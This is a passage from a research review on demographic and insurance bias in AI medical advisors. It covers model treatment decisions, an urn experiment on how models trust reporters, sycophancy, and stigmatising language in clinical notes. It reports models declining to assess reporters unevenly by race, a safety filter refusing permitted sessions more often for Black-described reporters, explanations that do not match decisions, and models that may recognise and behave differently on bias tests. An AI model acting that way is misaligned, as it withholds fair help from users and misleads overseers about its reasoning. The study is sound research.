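Newer models may also be less biased. A 2021 study gave the clinician-written pain cases to GPT-2 and GPT-3 and found that their treatment decisions differed by race and gender. Young and Matthews gave the same cases to much newer models and found no difference that remained significant after correction across the study. Developers now train models to follow instructions and avoid offensive or discriminatory answers, which may have removed the most obvious biases. But Young and Matthews also tested Llama 3.2 and Llama 3.3, which date from 2024, the same year as the first version of Omar's study. Model age therefore does not fully explain why Omar's study found large differences and Young and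 Matthews did not.

The type of cue probably matters too. In the pain study, the small advantage for Black patients was weaker when the prompt used names than when it stated race. Young and Matthews suggest that training may make models more careful when a prompt explicitly mentions race, though they did not test this. Vohra and Ravikiran used only names, and in the study of different cues, GPT-5.2 often failed to connect names with a race. The models Vohra and Ravikiran tested may be fair, or they may have treated applicants equally because they barely detected race from the names.

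Even a single name can create a false pattern. One version of Gemma 3 appeared to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than white men's. Most of that difference came from one of the two white male names, Greg Baker. If the researchers had used only that name, they might have concluded that the model was biased against white men.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four applications that were identical except for the name, the models ranked all four equally every time. Asked what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time. However, they also tied applications that differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties may reflect the identical content. The researchers had to mix stronger and weaker applications to get informative rankings, which made the purpose harder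 to see.

The kind of decision is another likely reason. How much pain a patient is in depends heavily on the injury or illness, and the clinical case explained between 79% and 99% of the variation in each configuration's ratings on the clinician-written cases. Symptoms may be less decisive in whether to order a precautionary scan or a mental health evaluation, so the patient's identity could affect the answer more. A patient's preference also matters most in decisions of this kind, so equal pain ratings are only modest reassurance about how identity affects them.

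Statistical correction explains part of the contrast, because a study that makes many comparisons will find some differences by chance. It does not account for Omar's results, which also remained significant after correction. With 1.7 million outputs, that study could detect much smaller differences than one based on 50 cases, but detecting a sixfold difference in mental health recommendations does not require a huge sample.

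### Class and insurance

Income and insurance may affect a model's advice differently from race. If training has made models cautious when a prompt mentions race, that caution may not extend to the word "uninsured". Coverage can also be a legitimate consideration, since a treatment the patient cannot afford may do them no good. So if a model advises insured and uninsured patients differently, the cause could be a learned prejudice or an adjustment for what they can afford.

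Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care*, gave three Chinese models 19 clinical cases in every combination of sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance, and collected 45,600 responses. The models recommended sending insured patients to another hospital or clinic 4.5 percentage points less often than uninsured patients. The difference for high-income patients was only 0.8 points. The effect of insurance was statistically significant in 16 of the 19 cases, but came mainly from one model, Qwen.

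Liu and colleagues interpret these referrals as a possible refusal to treat patients who might not pay. That is plausible, but a referral could also help an uninsured patient find cheaper care. Changing the patient's insurance also significantly changed how highly the models ranked the experts' preferred diagnosis in two cases, and changing income did so in five. These changes are harder to justify, because the researchers had chosen cases in which a patient's background should have little or no bearing on the diagnosis.

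The same study, unlike Omar's, found no difference by income or insurance in recommendations for advanced imaging. The two studies used different models and cases, and Liu and colleagues counted ultrasound as advanced imaging. Their results also reflect Chinese health care, where insurance has a different role. The difference in scans by income may therefore be real but not general.

Telling models to ignore details such as insurance does not guarantee that they will. *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* reports a test in which ten models rated the urgency of children's emergency cases. The researchers added one detail at a time, such as "Uninsured; no coverage for medical services", and instructed the models to judge only the clinical facts. Compared with its ratings when no detail was added, one version of Qwen 2.5 still changed its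 rating in 16.0% of comparisons, and in 5.3% after further training on triage cases. These figures cover every type of added detail, including arrival by ambulance, so they do not isolate the effect of insurance. Adding any extra line, whatever its content, might also have changed some ratings.

Young and Matthews describe another triage audit, in which homelessness, substance use and psychiatric history caused harmful changes in priority, but insurance, race and language did not. "Class" may therefore be too broad a category for a test. A model could treat homeless patients worse without responding to insurance, perhaps because homelessness carries more stigma or appears in different kinds of medical text.

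The study of doctors' names also shows that insurance coverage can change what a model assumes a patient wants. In some prompts, the patient was uninsured and paying out of pocket. Gillani and Baig used the models' choices to calculate how much more per visit a doctor rated 4.7 out of 5 could charge than one rated 3.9 and still be equally likely to be recommended. The difference was about $366 for a patient who was new in town and $47 for the uninsured patient. The models gave price much more weight for the uninsured patient, which is sensible if money is tight.

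This assumption would complicate a test of stated preferences in the same way as an assumption that Black patients want every possible treatment. If an uninsured patient says that low cost matters most, the advice may hardly change, because the model was already recommending the cheapest option. If the patient instead says they would rather pay more for a better doctor, the advice should change. If it doesn't, that would be better evidence that the model gives the patient's words too little weight.

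The Chinese audit compared patients with and without insurance, and the children's triage audit compared commercial insurance with none. Neither compared private insurance with Medicaid, which is the only difference between the two cancer patients' records. A model might treat a Medicaid patient like any other insured patient, or like a poor patient.

### Why a default gap does not settle the question

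The invented models A and B showed that a gap in default recommendations is not evidence of a discount. A gap like the one in scans can also make differences in responsiveness misleading. Suppose a model recommends a scan for a high-income patient and no further testing for a low-income patient with the same symptoms. If both say they want every test that might rule out something serious, and the model then recommends a scan for both, only the low-income patient's advice changes. If both say they would rather avoid tests, and the model recommends no scan for either, only the high-income patient's advice changes. The model follows both patients' preferences in each case, and their advice changes by different amounts only because the defaults differed.

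Equal default advice also doesn't show that a model gives everyone's stated preferences equal weight. A model could offer opioids to Black and white patients equally often, but respect a white patient's wish to manage without them and try to talk a Black patient out of the same wish.

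## Measuring how much a model trusts different speakers

To show that a model gives someone's words too little weight, a researcher needs to know how much weight the words deserve. Nobody can calculate that for a patient's wish, but probability theory gives an exact answer for a report about a simple game of chance. Arnold, Calvo and colleagues used such a game in *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models*. The wide gap mentioned earlier between how often models declined to judge Black reporters and white reporters came from one model, and most of the others did not show it.

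### A game with a right answer

The game has two urns, one with mostly red chips and the other with mostly blue chips in the same proportion. The model has to judge which urn the chips are being drawn from. The prompt gives it the make-up of both urns, the starting probability of each and the colour of one drawn chip. Another participant then draws a chip from the same urn and reports its colour. The report is true 80% of the time, but the model isn't told that figure and cannot check the chip.

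The model rates the reporter's reliability from 0 to 1, explains the rating in two or three sentences, and then gives its updated belief about the urn. Every reporter uses the same hedged wording ("My chip this round came up red, for what it's worth"), so only the description of the reporter differs. Some prompts call the reporter only "another participant", and others add an irrelevant detail such as being left-handed. The rest use a race or nationality word, or a combination such as "a Black male professor" or "a white elementary school girl".

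Arnold and colleagues tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic. They ran four of them at both low and high reasoning effort, which controls how much a model works through a problem before answering, making ten configurations. Each configuration saw each of the 22 descriptions 30 times, for 6,600 sessions.

### Why a reliability of one half makes a report worthless

Let p be the share of red chips in the red urn, which is also the share of blue chips in the blue urn, and let q be the probability that the reporter tells the truth. The reporter says "red" either after drawing a red chip and reporting it truthfully or after drawing a blue chip and misreporting it:

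P(red report | red urn) = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

P(red report | blue urn) = (1 − p)q + p(1 − q)

The report is informative only if these two probabilities differ. Arnold and colleagues measure the report's weight as the logarithm of the ratio of the first probability to the second, which is zero when the two are equal.

Suppose that three-quarters of the chips in the red urn are red and that both urns are equally likely at the start. If the reporter is right 80% of the time, the two probabilities are 0.65 and 0.35, so a red report should raise the model's belief in the red urn from 50% to 65%. A perfectly reliable reporter should raise it to 75%. If q is one half, both formulas give the same result:

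½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

If the reporter's reliability is 0.5, the reporter is equally likely to say "red" whichever urn is in play, so the model's belief should stay at 50%. A reliability of 0 would be more useful, because the model could reverse everything the reporter said. A model that states 0.5 therefore ignores the report, while a model that states 0.6 or 0.7 uses it but gives it too little weight.

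In nine of the ten configurations, the models did the remaining arithmetic almost perfectly, so the reliability they stated determined how far the report moved their belief. The exception was Claude Haiku 4.5, whose final belief was noticeably off in a fifth of its sessions.

### Declining and distrusting

Arnold and colleagues count an answer of exactly 0.5 as declining to assess the reporter. No more than 1.4% of sessions in any configuration produced an answer between 0.5 and 0.6, which suggests that declining is not just an extreme form of distrust, since that should also produce some answers just above 0.5. The original prompt defined 0.5 as "no information", which may have encouraged that answer. In a rerun without the definition, declines were rarer, but answers still clustered at exactly 0.5, and the rate of declining still differed by race (27% for reporters described as Black and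 3% for those described as white).

Each reporter therefore has a decline rate, π, and an average reliability in the sessions where the model assesses them, d. Since a decline counts as one half, the average over all sessions is:

overall reliability = (1 − π)d + π × ½ = d − π(d − ½)

The term π(d − ½) is the deficit, the reliability that a reporter loses because the model sometimes declines. The overall gap between two reporters then has two parts:

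overall gap = difference in trust when assessed − difference in deficits

GPT-5.6 Luna, the smaller of the two OpenAI models, showed the largest effect when set to high reasoning effort:

| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | Black-described | White-described | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of reporters declined | 46% | 9% | 37 points |
| Average trust when assessed | 0.85 | 0.81 | +0.04 |
| Deficit from declining | 0.162 | 0.027 | +0.135 |
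| Overall reliability | 0.69 | 0.78 | −0.094 |

For the Black-described reporters, the deficit is 0.46 × (0.85 − 0.5), or about 0.16. For the white-described reporters, it is 0.09 × (0.81 − 0.5), or about 0.03. The extra 0.04 of trust (0.85 versus 0.81) offsets part of the difference, leaving an overall gap of −0.094 (the published figures come from unrounded values). The model's overall estimate for white-described reporters was close to their true reliability of 0.8.

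An audit that dropped the declined sessions would have shown a small advantage for Black-described reporters. An audit of overall averages would have shown a disadvantage but understated the effect of declining. It would have shown no difference between the male professors, who both had an average reliability of 0.77, even though Luna declined the Black professor in 27% of sessions and the white professor in 10%.

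The largest difference was between two schoolboys. Luna declined the Black boy in 77% of sessions and the white boy in 17%, compared with 13% for a reporter with no description. Each of these figures comes from only 30 sessions, but the table compares groups of 150 sessions each, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference between those groups.

The extra trust is less certain, because Luna may have declined the Black-described reporters it would have trusted least, which would make its average trust in the rest misleadingly high. Arnold and colleagues recalculated the difference under the least and most favourable assumptions about the missing sessions, and it stayed positive, between 0.01 and 0.09.

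### How far other models differ

| Configuration | Declined, Black / white | Trust when assessed, Black / white | Overall gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 34% / 13% | 0.84 / 0.81 | −0.044 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, high effort | 46% / 9% | 0.85 / 0.81 | −0.094 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, low effort | 35% / 47% | 0.99 / 1.00 | +0.055 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra, high effort | 30% / 33% | 1.00 / 1.00 | +0.017 |
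| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 76% / 73% | 0.93 / 0.93 | −0.014 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, low effort | 15% / 13% | 0.79 / 0.77 | +0.013 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, high effort | 39% / 29% | 0.78 / 0.76 | −0.018 |
| Claude Opus 5, low effort | 0% / 0% | 0.92 / 0.89 | +0.033 |
| Claude Opus 5, high effort | 0% / 0% | 0.91 / 0.86 | +0.050 |

GPT-5.6 Terra showed the opposite pattern, declining to assess white-described reporters more often than Black-described ones. When it did assess reporters, it nearly always treated them as infallible. Opus never declined in 1,320 sessions. It trusted everyone too much, and Black-described reporters most, so its assessments of white-described reporters were more accurate. Haiku treated the two groups almost equally, ignoring about three-quarters of the reporters in each. However, when the description contained nothing else, it declined to assess "a Black participant" more often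 than "a white participant".

The tenth configuration, Claude Fable 5.1, is not in the table because a safety filter refused more than half of its sessions before the model produced any answer. The filter refused 66% of sessions with reporters described as Black and 41% of sessions with reporters described as white. Luna and Fable's filter therefore provide clear evidence that reporters described as Black are at a disadvantage, but the other four models do not.

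Irrelevant details such as being tall or arriving late also raised decline rates above those for an undescribed reporter, so race is not the only trigger. Models also do not always refuse most often when the person is Black. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (Khorramrouz and Levy, 2025) found generally higher refusal rates for historically marginalised groups. But in *VISTA* (2026), a test of models that interpret images, Qwen2-VL refused 51% of the time when the person was Asian, 37% when white and 35% when Black. Four of the six models in that test almost never refused.

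More reasoning did not make the models more even-handed in the urn game. With gender and status held constant, the racial difference in Luna's decline rate rose from 21 percentage points at low effort to 39 at high effort. Its overall decline rate hardly changed, so the extra reasoning mainly changed which reporters it declined. Opus's extra trust in reporters described as Black roughly doubled. Sonnet declined more reporters of all kinds at high effort (23%, up from 8%), while Terra declined slightly fewer.

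### What models write about their decisions

When the description was "Black", Luna mentioned identity in 65% of its explanations for declining. When the OpenAI models played in Spanish, they never mentioned identity in explaining declines for *negro*, the direct translation, but mentioned it in 70% of declines for *afrodescendiente*. Arnold and colleagues conclude that the models have learned to treat certain words, rather than the groups they name, as sensitive.

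These percentages describe the explanations, which are a poor guide to the decisions. At high effort, Luna declined "Indigenous" reporters 67% of the time, more often than for any other single race or nationality word, but mentioned identity in only 3% of its explanations.

Models also gave similar explanations for very different numbers. Luna gave a Black male professor 0.5, with the explanation that race, gender and profession played no part in its assessment. Opus gave a white participant 0.9, with the explanation that it had no track record for them but that nothing "gives me reason to discount their word". Having no track record was the most common reason in the experiment. After giving it, Luna declined more than 80% of the time and Sonnet between 13% and 35%. A reviewer who read only the explanations would have found statements of impartiality and no sign of unequal treatment.

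Arnold and colleagues attribute the declines to training that discourages models from using race. A model can comply by ignoring the person's race but still using their information, or by ignoring both, and the second is easier to learn. This explanation is plausible, but they tested only finished models and did not compare the same model before and after such training. If they are right, the unequal treatment results from an attempt to prevent prejudice, which fits poorly with Fricker's requirement that prejudice cause the injustice. Patients on Medicaid might also not receive the same unequal treatment, since developers may have given models less training about insurance than about race. The experiment did not vary insurance, and it varied social status only by contrasting professors with schoolchildren, who also differ in age.

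### Two instructions that failed and a rule that worked

Arnold and colleagues tested two prompt changes that a developer might try first to fix the problem. One warned Luna, at low effort, about the reporters: "Their reports are not always accurate." The warning was true, and a sensible response would have been to trust every reporter a little less. Average trust among assessed reporters did fall slightly, from 0.83 to 0.77. But Luna now declined 72% of the reporters described as Black, up from 34%, and 37% of those described as white, up from 13%. The racial difference therefore widened from 21 to 35 percentage points.

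The other instruction told the model to treat the description as irrelevant and assess the reporter as it would any participant. The model declined between 63% and 93% of every group, including reporters with no description. Telling a medical advisor to ignore a patient's race or insurance could likewise make it less responsive to everyone, and it might still pass a test that measured only differences between patients.

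What worked was letting the model find out whether it had been right. In a longer version of the game, the same reporter made twelve reports, and a program scored the stated reliability after each one:

score = 1 − (stated reliability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the report was true and 0 if it was false. A model that always states 0.5 scores 0.75. If the reporter is right 80% of the time, a model that always states 1 scores 0.80 on average, and one that always states 0.8 scores 0.84. No other number gives a higher average, so the rule rewards an accurate estimate.

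Scoring without revealing the truth mostly backfired. Luna, at low effort, declined almost every reporter in the first round, and its estimates stayed at 0.5 for all twelve rounds. Sonnet and Terra also declined most reporters, while Haiku declined fewer than before and Opus did not change. When the program also revealed the reporter's chip after each round, Luna's average estimate rose from 0.51 to 0.76 and stayed nearly the same for reporters described as Black and those described as white. In four of the five configurations tested this way, the racial gap in trust was below 0.02 by the last rounds.

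Luna, Terra and Sonnet declined nearly everyone at first, then reached equality by learning from the record. Opus at first trusted the Black-described reporter more (0.90, against 0.82 for the white-described one), then corrected itself. All four models needed several rounds of feedback about the same person, so a patient who asks an AI advisor a single question would get the first-round treatment.

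### Experts, users and strangers

The urn game leaves out real differences in expertise between speakers, which matter in medicine. Models respond strongly to claims of expertise. Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026), in *Who Endorsed It?*, added one line to exam questions saying that a person of a given rank thought a certain answer was right. On one set of medical questions, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 54% correctly without a suggestion. A wrong suggestion from a first-year medical student lowered its accuracy by 2 percentage points, and the same suggestion from a board-certified physician lowered it by 36.

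In *Authority Bias in Language Models*, Kumar and Chopra (2026) found that most of the eight models they tested were swayed more by an impersonal "verified source" than by a user who claimed to be an expert. When told that a verified source supported a wrong answer to a trivia question, seven of the models abandoned between 45% and 88% of the answers they had previously got right.

Ordinary users have less influence than credible sources but more than strangers. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found that four recent models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when the user attributed it to someone else. The rates varied widely by model. Sonnet 5 adopted the user's suggestion 78% of the time and a credible source's 98% of the time, compared with 21% and 27% for Opus 5. Yet Opus 5 was the model that never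 ignored a reporter in the urn game. It had no answer of its own there for the report to contradict, so how readily a model accepts a report about a chip may be a poor guide to how readily it changes its advice when a patient disagrees.

Because experts do know more, none of this is evidence of bias against a social group. The evidence on other facts about a speaker is more mixed:

- **People as sources:** Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, gave 13 models conflicting facts from two sources. The models generally preferred governments to newspapers and newspapers to individuals. A person's gender, age or academic title had only a weak effect, and most models slightly favoured women and older people.
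- **Nationality:** Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, asked four models to rate their agreement with statements on political, social and health topics. All four agreed less when the prompt attributed the same statements to a Chinese person.
- **Money:** Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, had five models decide, among other things, how much to lend a business owner. Most recommended about $5,000 more for men than for women. Demographic effects were small when the models chose how long to leave children with a babysitter.
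- **Real users:** Jain, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, found that a stored profile of the user made some models more agreeable, by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Political explanations moved closer to the user's views only when the model could infer those views accurately. The study had 38 participants, eight of them Black, which is too few to show whether either effect differs by race.

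Lerman and Dover also gave the same decisions to 1,000 people, who showed weaker and less consistent demographic bias than the models. But people's answers varied much more, which makes a small bias harder to detect. Deciding how much to lend someone also differs from deciding whether to believe what they say.

### When stated trust and behaviour differ

In the urn game, a model's stated trust determined how it used the report, probably because the prompt told it to apply Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability. In less structured tasks, a model's stated trust in a source often doesn't match how much it uses what the source reports. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models factual questions with numerical answers, told them that a named news site gave a different answer, and measured how far their answers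 moved. The size of the change was almost unrelated to the site's reliability (a correlation of 0.03, where 1 would be a perfect match).

This was partly because the models misjudged the sites. When the prompt asked for a reliability rating first, the ratings correlated at 0.41 with an established measure. The models also applied their own ratings inconsistently, with a correlation of only 0.46 between a model's rating and its movement. Asking for the rating raised the correlation between movement and actual reliability, but only to about 0.09.

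*Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) describes a similar mismatch between the trust that models expressed in human experts and algorithms and the choices they made when they had to bet on one or the other. In Schuster and colleagues' experiment, models that were asked directly which source was more credible contradicted their own behaviour in 38 of 195 comparisons.

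### From reports to preferences

The remedy that worked best in the urn game can't be used when a patient says that comfort matters more than extra time, because there is no hidden chip to reveal and score against. A developer could score something related, such as the model's prediction of whether the patient will say the same thing next month. That might correct unfair doubts about whether the patient means it, but it would not teach the model how far a sincere wish should change the recommended treatment. No formula settles that question the way Bayes' rule settles how far a trusted report should move the model's belief in the urn game.

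Developers also can't assume that the trust a speaker earns on checkable statements would carry over to their preferences. In *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, Guan (2026) showed six models the records of two villagers who forecast river levels, one right in 18 weeks out of 20 and the other in 10. The villagers then explained local events such as a recurring fever. In five of the six models, the better record made a villager's natural explanations more believable but hardly affected the believability of their explanations involving spirits. Preferences also differ in kind from forecasts, so a model might give no extra weight to the wishes of a patient who has always described her symptoms accurately.

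Research on deference also suggests that a model that readily accepts a patient's facts may not be as willing to act on the patient's values. Shapira and colleagues disabled a small set of connections that made two open models defer to users' false claims. The models then also responded less to reliable sources, but the change had no consistent effect on how much they flattered users or validated their moral views. Kumar and Chopra found that even deference to sources and deference to users depend on partly separate processes inside a model.

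The urn game's distinction between ignoring a statement and underweighting it does carry over. Suppose a researcher gives two models each of the two cancer patients' cases ten times, and the preference for fewer side effects always moves the recommendation for the privately insured patient by two points. For the patient on Medicaid, one model might move two points in five runs and not move in the other five, while the other might move one point every time. Both show the same average discount, but the first model ignores the patient's preference in half the runs, while the second gives it half weight in every run. If the researcher looked only at runs in which the advice moved, the first model would appear to have no discount. Basu's study ran each case once per model, so it could not have distinguished these patterns.

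In the urn game, an answer of exactly 0.5 shows that the model ignored the speaker. This is harder to recognise in a recommendation, which may stay the same because the model disregarded the preference, because the default already suited the patient, or because medical reasons outweighed the preference. Researchers can distinguish these explanations only when the default conflicts with the preference and clinicians agree that the preference should change the advice.

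## How a patient's words change in the medical record before a model reads them

In the urn game, every reporter used the same sentence, and most other experiments on AI advisors also gave the model the speaker's own words. But when a clinician consults an AI advisor about a patient, or a patient uploads a medical record, the model often reads someone else's account of what the patient wanted. That account can weaken or distort the preference before the model weighs it.

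Suppose a woman with torn knee cartilage tells her doctor, "I don't want surgery." When the doctor asks why, she says another doctor told her the operation was optional. The doctor could record this in several ways.

| Entry in the note | What it does to her preference |
|---|---|
| "Patient does not want surgery." | Keeps it |
| "Patient declined surgery." | Keeps it, and implies that somebody offered the operation |
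| "Patient refuses surgery." | Keeps it, but may make her sound uncooperative |
| "Patient claims she was told surgery is optional." | Drops it, and casts doubt on her reason |
| "Discussed surgery." | Drops it |

"Refuses" is sometimes fair, since a patient's refusal should rule out the operation and a softer word could understate it. The entry with "claims" is more harmful because it replaces her refusal with a doubtful report about what another doctor said, so a model could treat that entry as entirely accurate and still recommend surgery.

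### When software writes the first draft

Many clinicians now use ambient AI scribes, which listen to the conversation and draft the note. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* describes how speech recognition turns the sound into a transcript, further software may work out who said what, and a language model writes a draft from the result. The software can get the words right but assign them to the wrong person. If the doctor asked, "So you'd be happy to have the operation?", and the software attributed the words to the patient, the draft could record a wish that the patient never expressed.

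Transcription errors may also be more common for some patients than for others. In *Decoding disparities*, Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues (2024) tested four speech recognition systems on 860 utterances by patients talking to home-care nurses in New York. All four were less accurate for Black patients. *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era* reports that Amazon's general system had a median error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for white patients. That rate counts every wrong, missing or added word, including "um", so many of the errors were harmless, but losing "don't" from "I don't want surgery" would reverse its meaning. The utterances came from only five Black and five white patients, and newer systems may do better, so the size of the gap today is uncertain.

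When a patient needs an interpreter, the interpreter's mistakes can also enter the record. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, Rabotin, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) tested two scribes on five staged Spanish and English consultations in which the interpreter made 20 scripted mistakes. One scribe carried over into its notes eight of the ten mistakes in interpreting the patient and three of the ten in interpreting the clinician. The other carried over all ten of the first kind and two of the second. Mistakes in interpreting the patient reached the notes more often in this test, but 20 mistakes are too few for a reliable rate.

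Clinicians can correct an AI draft before signing it, but their edits can also make the patient sound worse. Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Stigmatizing Language in Clinical Documentation*, compared 66,297 sections of AI drafts with the versions that clinicians signed at one Californian health system. The share of sections containing at least one word from a list of 251 stigmatising terms rose from 21.4% in the drafts to 24.0% in the signed versions. These percentages probably exaggerate the problem, because the most common term, "control", made up more than a third of the matches in the drafts and is often harmless, as in "blood pressure control".

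When editing the scribe's notes, clinicians added "refused" 109 times and removed it 12 times. They added "declined" 593 times and removed it 229 times. Some of these edits may have restored a refusal that the scribe had missed. Zhou and colleagues did not break the results down by race or insurance, so we can't tell whether the edits differed between those groups of patients.

### Whose notes contain more doubt

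Researchers have studied race and doubt mainly in notes that clinicians wrote themselves. Beach, Harrigian and colleagues (2025), in *Racial bias in clinician assessment of patient credibility*, followed up the group's 2021 study of 9,251 notes, which 165 physicians at one clinic had written about 3,374 Black and white patients. The earlier study looked for three signs that a physician might doubt a patient:

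- **Judgement words**, such as "claims", "insists" and "adamant". The odds that a note contained one were 1.25 times as high for Black patients as for white patients (95% confidence interval 1.02 to 1.53).
- **Quotation marks** around the patient's words. The odds were 1.48 times as high (1.20 to 1.83).
- **Evidentials**, which attribute a statement to the patient, as in "the patient reports". Notes on Black patients contained 0.32 more of them on average (0.17 to 0.47).

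These figures adjust for some notes sharing a patient or a physician. Without that adjustment, the differences were larger, with odds ratios of 1.56 for judgement words and 1.94 for quotation marks. This is because Black patients were more likely to see physicians who wrote this way about all their patients. Prejudice against individual patients is therefore a less complete explanation, but an AI advisor that reads a Black patient's note still reads the wording that expresses doubt, whatever caused it.

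Quotation marks and evidentials are weak evidence that a clinician disbelieves a patient. Medical schools encourage students to quote patients, and "the patient reports a headache" may only record where the information came from. The 2025 study therefore used a narrower list of explicit terms, including "claims", "insists", "malingering" and "poor historian" (medical jargon for a patient who gives an unreliable account). It covered 13 million notes on 1.5 million patients. The table gives the odds of each type of language relative to the odds in notes on white patients, adjusted for age, insurance, diagnosis of addiction or severe mental illness, and other factors.

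| Patients | Any doubt | Doubt about sincerity | Doubt about competence | Praise, such as "good historian" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 1.29 | 1.16 | 1.50 | 0.82 |
| Hispanic | 0.99 | 0.88 | 1.20 | 0.95 |
| Asian | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.95 | 1.30 |

Black patients were worse off on every measure. Clinicians questioned Hispanic patients' honesty less often than white patients', but questioned their ability to give a clear account more often. These differences nearly cancel out in the overall figure of 0.99, and language barriers may explain the second. Clinicians doubted Asian patients less often and praised them more often. Beach and colleagues suggest the praise may reflect clinicians' surprise at a clear account from someone they perceive as foreign. A test that grouped all minority patients together would hide these differences.

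In an exception to the pattern for Black patients, clinicians used "drug-seeking" and "narcotic-seeking" less often about them than about other patients. In the filmed experiment described earlier, physicians also suspected drug-seeking less often when the patient was Black, although that difference could have been due to chance. Beach and colleagues suspect that clinicians avoid these terms for Black patients because they know the stereotype.

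Estimates of how common doubt is depend on which words a study counts. The 2025 study found explicit doubt in 0.82% of notes. *Race and Ethnicity and Clinician Linguistic Expressions of Doubt* (Lee, Aysola and colleagues, 2024) found doubt in 71% of 54,936 hospital admission notes, because it also counted routine words such as "reports" and "denies". The racial difference was similar, with the odds of doubt 1.21 times as high for Black patients (1.14 to 1.28). To show how clinicians could write more neutrally, Lee and colleagues change "She claims her last drink was 3 weeks ago" to "Her last drink was 3 weeks ago". A doctor may be reluctant to state that as fact without checking it. A wish such as "she does not want surgery" is easier to record plainly, because the doctor has heard it from the person who knows best.

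None of these studies measured how clinicians record patients' wishes. Annotators in the 2025 study counted "he insists he has stopped drinking" as doubt but not "he insists on being seen by a cardiologist", because the second makes the patient sound demanding rather than untruthful. That rule was sensible for a study of credibility, but it excluded many statements of patients' wishes, which matter most here.

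There is less evidence on insurance. Walker, Love and colleagues (2025) analysed notes on 11,630 intensive care patients at a Boston hospital between 2001 and 2012 in *Application of CARE-SD text classifier tools*. Phrases expressing doubt were 2.32 times as frequent in notes on patients with government insurance as in notes on privately insured patients, and 4.94 times as frequent in notes on patients paying for themselves. They found no clear difference between Black and white patients (ratio 1.06, interval 0.88 to 1.27).

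These ratios are much larger than those for race in the other studies, but they are less trustworthy. Walker and colleagues did not adjust them for illness, addiction or age, all of which may differ between insurance groups. Most of the patients with government insurance were on Medicare, so the ratio for that group is weak evidence about Medicaid patients. Only 107 patients were self-paying, and the width of the confidence interval (2.69 to 8.25) suggests that the result depends on about a dozen phrases.

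### How the wording changes decisions

Mary Catherine Beach, who led the 2021 and 2025 studies, also worked on a randomised experiment published in 2018 that tested whether such wording affects the next clinician. The researchers gave each of 413 medical students and residents one of two notes about a 28-year-old man with sickle cell disease, an inherited blood disorder that causes attacks of severe pain. Both notes contained the same medical facts, but in one he "still has 10/10 pain" and in the other he was "insisting that his pain is 'still a 10'".

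Readers of the stigmatising note had more negative attitudes towards the man, scoring 20.3 on a scale from 7 to 35, compared with 25.1 for readers of the neutral note. The residents also chose his treatment, and those who read the stigmatising note treated his pain less aggressively (4.7 compared with 5.3 on a scale from 2 to 7). These are the journal's corrected figures. The notes differed in about 20 ways, including a remark about his girlfriend's shoes on the bed, so the experiment cannot show how much the expressions of doubt contributed.

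One of those differences shows how a note can also record a preference the patient never expressed. In the neutral version the man "is not tolerating" his oxygen mask, and in the other he "refuses" it. A reader of the second version would think he had chosen not to wear the mask, when he may have been unable to bear it.

Language models react to such wording in much the same way. In *Artificial Intolerance*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on notes about patients with sickle cell disease, obesity, cirrhosis (scarring of the liver) and fibromyalgia (widespread pain). Clinical experts wrote a neutral note for each condition. The researchers then replaced up to 21 words, phrases or sentences with versions that expressed doubt, blamed the patient or insulted their character. They also varied names, ages, genders and races, which produced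 1,920 prompts per model for each condition.

Each model chose among four treatment plans, scored from 0 for the most limited to 100 for the most comprehensive. All nine chose less intensive care when the notes contained stigmatising language. Altering a single sentence changed decisions significantly, and more alterations had a larger effect. Expressions of doubt lowered the treatment scores more than blame or insults did. The effect was largest for fibromyalgia, which has no laboratory test, and smallest for sickle cell disease.

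The wording affected treatment far more than the patient's name, age, gender or race did. This fits the recent audits that found little effect of race labels, and it suggests that a model could pass such an audit and still treat Black patients worse if their notes contain more doubt. The comparison is somewhat uneven, though, because it sets up to 21 changes to a note against a change of label. The stigmatising notes also left out some information. In the neutral sickle cell note, the man had difficulty getting to an appointment because he had moved. The stigmatising note mentions the move, but not as the reason, and records that he "no-showed". A model that treats the two notes differently may be responding partly to the missing explanation.

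This experiment is relevant to preferences because, in the obesity, cirrhosis and fibromyalgia cases, a lower treatment score often means that the model granted less of the patient's request. In the obesity case, the patient asks for an MRI scan and an orthopaedic consultation, and the highest-scoring plan includes the scan and a referral to orthopaedic surgery. The top plans for cirrhosis and fibromyalgia also give the patients the main things they ask for. In the neutral obesity note, the man "is requesting" the scan, and in the stigmatising one he is "adamant about getting" it.

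But every version of these notes contained the request, so Huang and colleagues could not measure what the models would have recommended without it. The stigmatising language may have made the models give the patients' requests less weight, or it may have lowered their recommendations for anyone described that way, regardless of the request.

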